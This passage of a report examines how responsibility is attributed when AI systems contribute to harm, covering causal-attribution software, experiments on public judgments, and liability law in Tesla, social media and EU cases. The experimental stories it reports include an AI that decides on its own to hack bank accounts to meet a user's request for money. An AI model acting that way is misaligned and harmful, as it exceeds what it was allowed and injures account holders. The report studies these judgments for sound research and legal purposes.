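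4. It removes each supposed cause, runs the events again and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

A table that nobody read would be discarded at the second stage. For each agent, the final report states which duties applied, whether the agent breached them, how far the breach contributed and how serious the harm was. It can therefore record that an agent breached a duty but that the breach made no difference. Du and Chen say that the degrees "need not sum to one" and do not apportion legal liability.

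The researchers tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. They introduced faults and compared each method's scores with the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model judging the log, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not see the correct answers. In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, a solver and the aggregator were both causes, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the failure if fulfilled.

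These results partly depend on how Du and Chen defined the correct scores. They used degrees of responsibility and registered duties, which Audita also uses to calculate its scores, so a method that divides responsibility differently will look inaccurate even if its division is reasonable. Shapley values also had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the smallest of the three language models did the work.

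The other test, CulpaBench, consists of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated robot facility, whose structures are based on 42 public records of robot accidents. The structures include duplicated causes, causes held in reserve and omissions. Audita's error was zero on every structure, while the language-model judges averaged 0.30 to 0.34 and Shapley values 0.45. This result shows that the software correctly applies its own definition to events that can be rerun exactly, but not how it would perform after a real accident.

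The most useful finding for investigators comes from 300 incidents for which no agent was responsible. Audita attributed none of them to an agent, while the language-model judges attributed every one to an agent, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". The judges were older open models, and newer ones may do better, but an investigator who uses a language model to read logs should first test it on some incidents that were nobody's fault.

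Audita's guarantees depend on two demanding assumptions. The investigator must be able to rerun the system exactly, which is often impossible with hosted models, and the record must contain every way in which the agents influenced each other. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita failed to detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much to any agent. On the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases. Two of the three language-model judges did about as well, at 41.3% and 41.8%, and the third did clearly better, at 51.1%. The dosing case violates both assumptions, because nobody can rerun the doctor and no message log would show her glancing at a table on the wall.

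### What a calculation can settle

A formula is most useful when the parties choose it before anything goes wrong. A hospital group that applied the same measure to all its incidents would at least treat similar cases alike, and nobody could pick the measure that suited them after seeing the results. The group would still need to justify its choice, since the measures differ so much.

Calculations can also clear people and components of causing the harm. The faulty control unit did not cause the braking failure, and the unread table did not cause the overdose. This kind of finding is more reliable than a percentage because it requires only a correct account of the causes. But it clears the supplier only of causing this failure, and the control unit still needs repairing.

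A calculation can show how much missing evidence matters. Suppose nobody can establish whether the doctor read the misprinted table. If she did, the model and the table each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If she did not, the table's degree is 0 and the model's is 1, provided that we may hold fixed the fact that she did not read it. An investigator can report both sets of values without guessing which is correct. C and A have a degree of 1 either way, so the uncertainty does not affect them.

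Calculation cannot determine who had which duty. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of them. Duties also affect which causes are included in the calculation. The doctor did not check the dose, but neither did the hospital's cleaner, and a check by either of them would have prevented the overdose. Only the doctor's omission is listed as a cause, because the hospital's rules required the doctor to check.

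## Do people judge the AI's part in a harm reliably?

People judge the AI's part in a harm only partly reliably. When they rate how much an AI system caused a harm, their answers depend on whether the harm would have happened without the system, and also on who intended the harm, who broke a rule and how the story describes the system. This matters because juries, journalists and investigators often choose among necessary causes by intuition. The NTSB put the operator's distraction first in Tempe, and Amazon put "user error" first, although other conditions were probably necessary in both cases.

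### The bank-hacking experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with people recruited online in the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story in which a man's exchange with an AI system leads to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how blameworthy it was and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party, so a lower score means they thought the party was more necessary.

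In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI chose to do it by hacking. They rated the AI 80.4 for causality and the user 42.2. They also judged the AI more necessary to the outcome (16.1 against 38.3, where lower means more necessary), so the difference in causality ratings could, on its own, just reflect judgments of necessity.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hack, the causal ratings reversed, with the user at 82 and the AI at 62.2. Yet participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user. The AI's causal rating was about the same whether it chose only the means (79.5) or the goal as well (78.1).

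The third, fourth and fifth experiments had about 160 participants each. The third swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The fourth added the AI's developer, which had either released the system despite knowing it could suggest attacks on banks or failed to test it properly. The fifth divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The table gives the rounded average ratings.

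| Experiment and story | How far each party caused the loss | How likely the loss was without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | AI 80, user 42 | AI 16, user 38 |
| 2. User orders the hack | AI 62, user 82 | AI 22, user 24 |
| 2. User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | AI 80, user 51 | AI 19, user 41 |
| 2. AI chooses both goal and means | AI 78, user 48 | AI 29, user 48 |
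| 3. AI orders the hack, human does it | AI 56, human 84 | AI 31, human 29 |
| 3. AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | AI 27, human 93 | AI 46, human 23 |
| 4. User orders the hack, developer ignored the risk | AI 54, user 86, developer 78 | AI 24, user 59, developer 29 |
| 4. User asks for money, developer did too little testing | AI 73, user 38, developer 82 | AI 19, user 57, developer 28 |
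| 5. User orders the hack | Model 52, tool 57, user 89 | Model 21, tool 19, user 20 |
| 5. User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | Model 69, tool 78, user 25 | Model 24, tool 21, user 31 |

### Equally necessary, but not equally causal

In the second, third and fifth experiments, participants thought the human and the AI were about equally necessary whenever one ordered the other to hack the accounts. They still rated the human as much more of a cause, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

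The fourth experiment shows a wider gap. Participants gave the user who ordered the hack the highest causal rating, although they thought the loss was far more likely to have happened without him than without the AI or the developer. (They may have expected somebody else to misuse such a dangerous system, and so rated the chance of any hack rather than this one.) When the user asked only for money, his causal rating fell from 86 to 38, but the rating for what would have happened without him barely changed. Necessity can't explain that drop, so the higher rating probably reflected his intention and his breaking of the law.

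Autonomy seems to matter too. An AI that carried out the order scored 62 and a human who did the same scored 84, though the two did not differ significantly in how necessary participants thought they were. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having little choice about following an instruction, whereas a human could have refused.

Necessity may still have some influence on judgments of cause. When one party chose the crime independently, participants usually rated that party both more causal and more necessary. These ratings can't show whether participants thought the party more causal because it seemed more necessary, or picked a culprit first and then assumed that the harm depended on the culprit.

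Some of the comparisons also changed several things at once. The story in which the user orders the hack calls him "malicious", and the story in which he only asks for money doesn't, so the reversal in the second experiment can't be attributed to the AI's autonomy alone.

Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer reduced the user's causal rating from 51 to 38. But in the second experiment, where the user scored 51, the user wanted the money for a political campaign. The developer story left out that detail, as did the first experiment, where the user scored 42. Most of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the developer. Splitting the AI into two components is more likely to have had a real effect, because the user's rating in that version was 25, well below both 51 and 42.

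### Mock jurors and the radiologist

Experiments with medical cases have studied how an AI's advice changes people's judgment of a human. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

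The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and seeing the bleed would presumably have prevented the same harm. Part of the difference is still reasonable, because a radiologist who overrules a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed, and an AI's failure to find it is some evidence that the bleed was hard to see. How much weight each fact deserves depends on how often the AI is wrong.

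When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. That would explain why they punish a radiologist who overrules it, but it fits this result less well, because people who assume the AI is right should have been more lenient towards a radiologist who agreed with it.

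In a follow-up study, all 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had seen no bleed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Participants were asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the extra reading showed more care even though it made no difference to the harm. Penn State quotes a co-author who worries that such judgments push radiologists to agree with AI, leading to unnecessary follow-up tests.

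Other evidence suggests that people don't punish every disagreement with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The survey described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and stated that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

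American adults rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose at 5.45 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it at 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice scored about the same (5.16 and 5.03). *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found the same pattern in an earlier American sample. Both German groups also thought it less reasonable to reject the standard dose than to accept it, and saw no meaningful difference for the nonstandard one. Overall, the physicians were about two thirds of a point more lenient than the American adults.

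Studies comparing blame for humans and machines also conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, a healthcare study that found little difference, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision. No consistent tendency to be hard or easy on AI has emerged, so an investigator can't correct for one.

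### Hindsight bias

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias mainly affects judgments of foreseeability and negligence, and legal training does not remove it. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case but told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew it thought the harm more foreseeable and more often found negligence. Earlier studies of judges had produced mixed results.

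*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once somebody points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. Jurors may react the same way when a lawyer shows them the three most alarming messages from a long chatbot conversation.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested whether people consider it a mistake to let the outcome influence their judgement. In their main story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. Some participants read that no flood came, and others that a flood killed three people. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer was more negligent. But when other participants saw both endings side by side, about 80% rated a flood as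 nearly equally likely in both. Most people therefore seem to reject the outcome's influence once they notice it. Fewer rejected it when judging punishment, with only 49% saying the two farmers deserved the same punishment.

Nobes (2023) suggests that some outcome effects may be rational, because a harm can be evidence of a risk. For example, an overdose is a good reason to suspect that a model makes more errors than its developer believed. This argument is much weaker if the hospital already knows the error rate from thousands of logged answers, because one more error then adds almost no evidence about that rate.

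### Mistakes or judgments of responsibility?

On one view, an investigator should treat the uneven causal ratings as errors. The user did the same thing whether the story described the AI as one system or as two components, so nothing about him justifies the lower rating. The higher rating for a human than for an AI that carries out the same order is also a poor guide to factual cause, because the accounts are emptied either way.

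On the other view, the ratings reflect the purpose of legal responsibility. Hart and Honoré gave free and deliberate acts a special place among causes, and the law treats someone who orders a theft differently from someone who makes a vague request for money. Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense, which is a reason to take common sense seriously.

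Psychologists offer another reason not to assume that people are confused. *When Possibility Informs Reality* (Mandel and Spellman) argues that people who imagine how things might have gone differently look for ways to prevent a bad outcome, while people who think about causes look for things that tend to occur together with it. In the dosing case, someone could say without contradiction that a working alarm would have prevented the overdose and that the wrong output caused it. *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning* (Spellman and Kincannon, 2001) adds that counterfactual reasoning can't be the basis of every causal judgment, because some outcomes have several sufficient causes.

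The second view seems right about intention and rule-breaking, but it doesn't justify the effects of splitting the AI or of hindsight. Kneer and Skoczeń's side-by-side comparison would be a good way to separate the two kinds of case, but Carro and Lagnado didn't run it. In such a comparison, most people would probably stand by a higher rating for the user who ordered the hack, but drop the difference that depends on how many parts the AI has.

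Even a sound judgment of responsibility can mislead if a report presents it as a finding about causation. The AI's part in the hack matters even though the user is guilty of ordering it. Participants themselves thought the loss unlikely without the AI, and a bank that wants to prevent the next attack needs to know about the AI's part.

All this evidence comes from people reading short fictional stories, mostly online. They did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, and the stories gave them facts that a real investigator would have to establish. Carro and Lagnado used a single scenario about a crime, so their results may not apply to the dosing case, where nobody meant any harm. The medical experiments mostly measured judgments of fault, specifically whether a doctor had been careful enough.

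### Recording the counterfactual finding first

A simple safeguard is to record the but-for finding for each condition before anyone ranks the causes. If a report on the dosing case lists the output, the omitted check and the disabled alarm as equally necessary and then ranks the doctor first, readers can see that the ranking depends on her duty to check.

None of these experiments tested this safeguard directly. Spellman and Kincannon report that making a counterfactual judgment can change later causal ones, so the order probably matters. But an investigator who records the finding first still knows the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń asked some participants to estimate the probability of a flood before learning the outcome, which helped only a little. The outcome's effect on what participants thought the farmer had reason to believe fell from 0.78 to 0.49 standard deviations, a reduction that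 was not statistically significant. Showing participants both possible outcomes worked better. So did an expert's statement that the chance of a flood had been 5%, although more than half of the participants still gave a higher figure.

Investigators can use similar methods, such as taking the model's error rate from logs made before the incident and considering how the same decisions could have ended harmlessly. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving an expert witness only the information the defendant had at the time. A colleague who hasn't heard about the injury could likewise assess the doctor's decision.

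Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that an investigator can also check a draft ranking of causes by rereading it as if a junior doctor had supplied the wrong dose, or as if the AI were one system instead of a model and several tools. If the order of the causes changes, the investigator should identify in the report a difference in duty, knowledge or control that justifies the change.

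## How do courts divide the loss among several necessary causes?

A court can make one wrongdoer pay for an entire harm, even if their act could not have caused it alone. Other rules determine whether that wrongdoer can pass on some of the cost, and who bears the loss if a responsible party has no money. These rules differ between countries and between American states.

Under California's standard jury instruction on the first point, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing a harm is responsible for it even if another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. A small contribution can be enough, since the notes to the Council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* quote a decision stating that "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". The developer in the dosing case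 therefore cannot avoid responsibility at this stage by pointing to the omitted check and the disabled alarm.

### Collecting the money

Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any liable party. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. A party that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others for the excess.

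Suppose that the patient's loss is 1,000,000, and that the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the hospital for the alarm and 20% to the doctor for the check. (The doctor is self-employed here, because a hospital usually has to answer for its employees' carelessness.)

| Rule and situation | Patient receives | Developer bears | Hospital bears | Doctor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
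| Joint and several, all solvent | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Several only, all solvent | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Joint and several, developer insolvent | 1,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Several only, developer insolvent | 500,000 | 0 | 300,000 | 200,000 |

When everyone can pay, the two rules lead to the same final result. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full amount from the hospital, which then has to recover 500,000 from the developer and 200,000 from the doctor. Under several liability, she has to win against all three to collect the full amount.

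When the developer is insolvent, the patient bears the loss of its 500,000 share under several liability, while the hospital and the doctor bear it under joint and several liability. The table assumes that the court splits this loss between them in proportion to their own shares, 30 to 20. Without such a rule, a hospital that had paid the patient in full could recover only the doctor's 200,000 and would bear the remaining 800,000.

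Although the hospital has only 30% of the responsibility, it was a cause of the whole injury, because a working alarm would have prevented all of it. Defendants complain that joint and several liability is unfair to a party with a small share and a lot of money, such as the hospital, which bears 60% of the loss here. But if either the hospital or an innocent patient has to bear the risk that the developer can't pay, there is a good case for choosing the hospital.

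Many American states mix the two rules. In California, Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, kept joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but made liability several for pain and other non-economic harm. If 600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, she could collect all of that from the hospital and the doctor, plus their half of the other 400,000, for a total of 800,000. English law makes parties liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, and a 1978 statute lets the court set contributions between them that are "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility.

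### What the percentages measure

Section 8 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts lists two factors for assigning percentages of responsibility. One is the nature of each person's conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm.

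The first factor is easy to apply to the dosing case. A developer that sold the model after its own tests had shown tenfold errors should bear a larger share of the loss than one whose careful tests had found none. A pharmacy that disabled its alarm to avoid paying for its upkeep should bear a larger share than one that disabled it for an hour during a repair.

The second factor is harder to apply. The output, the omitted check and the disabled alarm were each necessary for the whole injury, so "strength" can't mean how necessary each one was. The Restatement's commentary suggests considering when the conduct occurred, how remote it was from the harm, and how closely the harm matches the risks that the conduct created. These considerations resemble those that limit the scope of liability, and a court can weigh them without deciding whether causation comes in degrees.

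The commentary also explains that the percentages are of "responsibility" because calling them shares of causation would wrongly suggest that a court can divide a single injury by its causes. If instead the overdose damaged the patient's kidneys and a nurse's unrelated mistake injured the patient's arm, the court can separate the two injuries first and then assign percentages for each. Unlike Shapley shares, the percentages do not follow from a formula, and two juries could reasonably reach different figures on the same facts.

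### When the injured person was careless too

American lawyers call rules that reduce damages when the injured person was partly responsible comparative fault, and English lawyers call them contributory negligence. Suppose the doctor's 20% belongs instead to the patient, who hid that she was taking another drug that made the overdose more harmful. She can now claim 800,000.

If the developer is insolvent, the hospital pays the whole 800,000 under full joint and several liability, or 300,000 under several liability. Some states use a compromise that divides the developer's unpaid 500,000 among the remaining parties, including the patient, in proportion to their shares. The hospital then pays 600,000.

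A claimant's own carelessness can also defeat the claim altogether. California only reduces damages by the claimant's share of the blame, however large, but since 2023 Florida has barred most negligence claims by people who were more than half to blame. In a few states, any carelessness by the claimant that contributed to the harm is still a complete defence.

A claimant's carelessness reduces the damages only if it contributed to the harm. In the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1002. Premises Liability*, jurors first decide whether the claimant was negligent and then whether that negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. They assign the claimant a percentage of responsibility only if they answer yes to both. English courts apply the same rule to seat belts. Under *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a passenger who was not wearing one normally loses 25% of the damages if the belt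 would have prevented the injury altogether and 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. If the belt would have made no difference, the passenger loses nothing.

Outside such standard situations, the figures are rough. In the Scottish case *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus. Applying the same rule to the same facts, the trial judge reduced her damages by 90%, the appeal court by 70% and the UK Supreme Court by 50%.

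The UK Legal Statement applies these ordinary rules to people who rely on AI, and uses route planning as an example. In a similar case invented for this report, a navigation system's wrong directions are a necessary cause of two accidents. The driver who followed them down an unfamiliar but normal-looking road was probably not careless, but the driver who followed them around a "road closed" barrier probably was, because that driver could see that the directions were wrong. What the developer led people to expect also matters. Relying on the system is less careless if its advertising promises that it knows about every closed road than if it warns that its data may be a week old.

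### One contributor among thousands

Percentages are hard to assign when thousands of people contributed to the loss. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a man had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed one victim. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for therapy and lost income under a federal law that requires offenders to pay for their victims' losses. Thousands of other people had seen images of her, and her losses would have been about the same without him.

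Three months earlier, in *Burrage*, the same Court had required but-for causation before lengthening a prison sentence. It did not require it here, because every offender could then have avoided paying by pointing to all the others. But it also refused to make one possessor pay for all of the victim's losses. The majority told trial courts to order an amount that reflects the defendant's relative role in causing those losses. Those courts could consider the likely number of other offenders, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on or helped to make them.

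Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought that any such amount would be arbitrary and that the statute therefore allowed no award. Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have held each offender liable for the full loss. Congress later kept the idea of a relative role but set a minimum of $3,000 per defendant.

A similar problem could arise if dozens of chatbots repeated the same false accusation against somebody who then lost their job. Perhaps no single chatbot's answer was necessary, and no developer's contribution was large. *Paroline* gives a court a reason not to excuse every developer, though it interprets a criminal restitution statute and does not bind a court hearing an ordinary civil claim. It also provides no formula for dividing the loss. If 50 developers contributed, equal shares would be 2% each, but a developer whose chatbot kept repeating the accusation after a complaint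 should pay more.

### A driver and Autopilot: *Benavides v. Tesla*

The chatbot suits over suicides and attacks are still undecided, so two verdicts about other technologies are the closest guides to how a jury might divide responsibility. The first verdict concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected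 Autopilot to avoid the collision.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled, and that Tesla owed compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

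Florida law generally makes liability several in negligence cases, meaning each defendant owes only its own share. Tesla's $42.6 million is 33% of the total, so the jury must have put the whole loss at about $129 million. McGee's share was the remaining $86 million or so, which the plaintiffs cannot collect from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

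Only Tesla has to pay the punitive damages, so they do not follow the percentages. Tesla's total bill of $243 million is nearly twice the entire loss, although the jury held it one third responsible. Readers who see only the total in a headline therefore learn little about how the jury divided responsibility.

The verdict also leaves room to dispute what the crash depended on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, describes three features that the plaintiffs said were missing. One would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, another would have used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the car's lane. The Chamber argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee was overriding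 the system by pressing the accelerator.

The first two features would have helped only if they had changed McGee's behaviour. If he would have reached for his phone in any car, blocking Autopilot on that road would probably have made no difference. He testified that he was relying on Autopilot, which is evidence that he would have been more careful without it. The third feature could have prevented the crash without any change in his behaviour, if it would have worked while he was pressing the accelerator. The Chamber's point about other cars in 2019 is mainly relevant to whether Tesla's design was defective rather than to causation, because the lack of a feature can be a necessary cause of a crash even if no manufacturer offered it at the time.

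Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but the state's attorney general has made overlapping arguments to the appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

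### The Los Angeles social media verdict

The second verdict came in March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. had started using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Instagram, and 30% to YouTube.

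On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors answered whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", and whether its failure to warn was. They did not have to decide whether social media was the main cause of her difficulties. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. That evidence could have persuaded jurors that Instagram made no difference, but showing that her home life had also contributed was not a defence.

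Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that a cupcake contained very little baking soda but that the soda was a substantial factor in the baking, according to The Washington Times (2026). The comparison illustrates well how a small, insufficient cause can still be necessary, since the cake would not have risen without the soda. It doesn't help to show that Instagram was such a cause, which was the disputed question.

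The content that K.G.M. watched was another possible cause, but Section 230 protects the companies from liability for it. In a pretrial *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court allowed Meta to argue that the content had caused the injuries. But she held that there was evidence that features that drew users into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor. A platform does not gain immunity merely because the claim would not have arisen without somebody else's content. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* criticizes this focus on design as a way to dodge both Section 230 and the First Amendment. On causation, at least, the judge's approach is sound, because endless scrolling has no effect without content, so both the feature and the content can be necessary.

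The 70% compares Meta with YouTube and does not measure how much of her suffering came from Instagram. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's second *Verdict Form*, which dealt with damages, jurors could give percentages only to those two companies, and the percentages had to total 100. The form had no line for her family, or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. If the jury had been able to consider everyone, and had assigned 40% to the two companies together, the same 70/30 split would have given Meta 28% and YouTube 12%. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the total included the driver's share although he was not on trial, so Tesla's 33% and Meta's 70% are not comparable.

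A California defendant who wants jurors to assign some of the responsibility to other people needs evidence against them. In *Kelton v. Madrigal* (2023), the trial judge refused to give an instruction on dividing responsibility among several people because there was no "substantial evidence" to support it. The proposed instruction would also have required jurors to calculate the total damages without considering anyone's percentage of responsibility. This is a sensible precaution, because jurors who think a defendant is only slightly responsible might otherwise lower the total and then also give the defendant a smaller share of it.

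Judge Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her finding that the evidence was enough to show that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), and the appeals appear to be undecided.

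### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to products already on the market by then, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. A patient's rights may therefore depend on when the developer released the model.

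Liability under the Directive does not require fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 10 allows courts to presume some of this:

- Courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
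- They presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- They presume either or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence.

In the dosing case, the developer counts as the manufacturer. The patient could argue that a tenfold dose in answer to a routine question is an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that its instructions required an independent check, and a court must consider those instructions when deciding how much safety people could expect. If the court still finds a defect, it can easily presume that the defect caused the injury, because overdose injuries are typical of a tool that recommends excessive doses. To rebut that presumption,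 the developer would need evidence such as the draft order showing that the doctor had already typed in the tenfold dose.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that also caused the damage does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. Both the omitted check and the disabled alarm fall under this rule, so the developer owes the patient the full 1,000,000. Under the same rule, the driver's 67% share would not have reduced the compensation Tesla owed the victims.

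However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Failing to check a model's output can therefore affect compensation differently depending on who failed to check it, even when the developer's product is equally defective. A doctor's failure to check the model's dose against a handbook does not reduce the patient's compensation, but a man at home who asks a chatbot how many tablets to take and ignores the leaflet in the box may lose part of his.

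Under Article 12, if the developer built its dosing tool on another company's general-purpose model, and that model made the tool defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The company that pays can usually recover from the other, but a small software company that supplies a component can rule out such a claim in its contract with the company that uses the component.

A hospital that only uses the tool is not liable under the Directive. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it on the hospital's own records, and then put it into service. Otherwise, national law governs both the patient's claim against the hospital and the developer's claim for a contribution from it.

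In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such national claims too, when they were based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault led to the AI system's output or to its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A patient suing the hospital can therefore rely only on presumptions in national law, if there are any.

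### Should the developer bear the whole loss?

One argument for making the developer pay the whole loss is that the developer can correct an error once for all its customers, whereas each hospital can only catch errors one at a time. The developer can also insure against the losses and include the cost in its price, which spreads it among everyone who benefits from the model. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, and his opinion became one of the main justifications for strict product liability.

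In its brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a Florida decision that manufacturers do not have to insure the public against every injury involving their products. The Chamber predicts that companies will abandon new safety features if they have to pay for accidents that reckless users cause. This concern may be fair when punitive awards are large and unpredictable, but it is less convincing for the compensation in that case, because Tesla had to cover only a third of the victims' loss.

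A stronger objection is that deployers will take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes. Suppose a hospital asks the model 20,000 dosing questions a year. With the alarm off, the earlier rate of 1 overdose in 5,000 answers would mean about 4 overdoses a year. If each costs 1,000,000, a working alarm would save 4,000,000 a year. Keeping it properly adjusted might cost 100,000. A hospital that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to spend that money, though its staff have other reasons to protect patients.

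Any share above 2.5% would make the alarm worth paying for, so the hospital's share does not have to be exactly right to solve this problem. A more expensive precaution that prevented the same overdoses for 2,000,000 a year would still be worthwhile overall, but a hospital that bears 30% of the loss would save only 1,200,000 and might not take it. When every cause is necessary, each party could prevent the whole loss but expects to pay for only part of it. Basing the shares on fault helps, because a hospital that is careless while everybody else is careful can then expect to bear the whole loss.

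The patient's main concern is who has to pay her first, while the argument about care is about who finally bears the loss. A court can address both by requiring the developer to compensate her in full and then letting it recover the hospital's share. She doesn't have to sue three parties, and the hospital still has a reason to keep its alarm on. This seems better than leaving the whole loss with the developer or making the patient collect separate shares.

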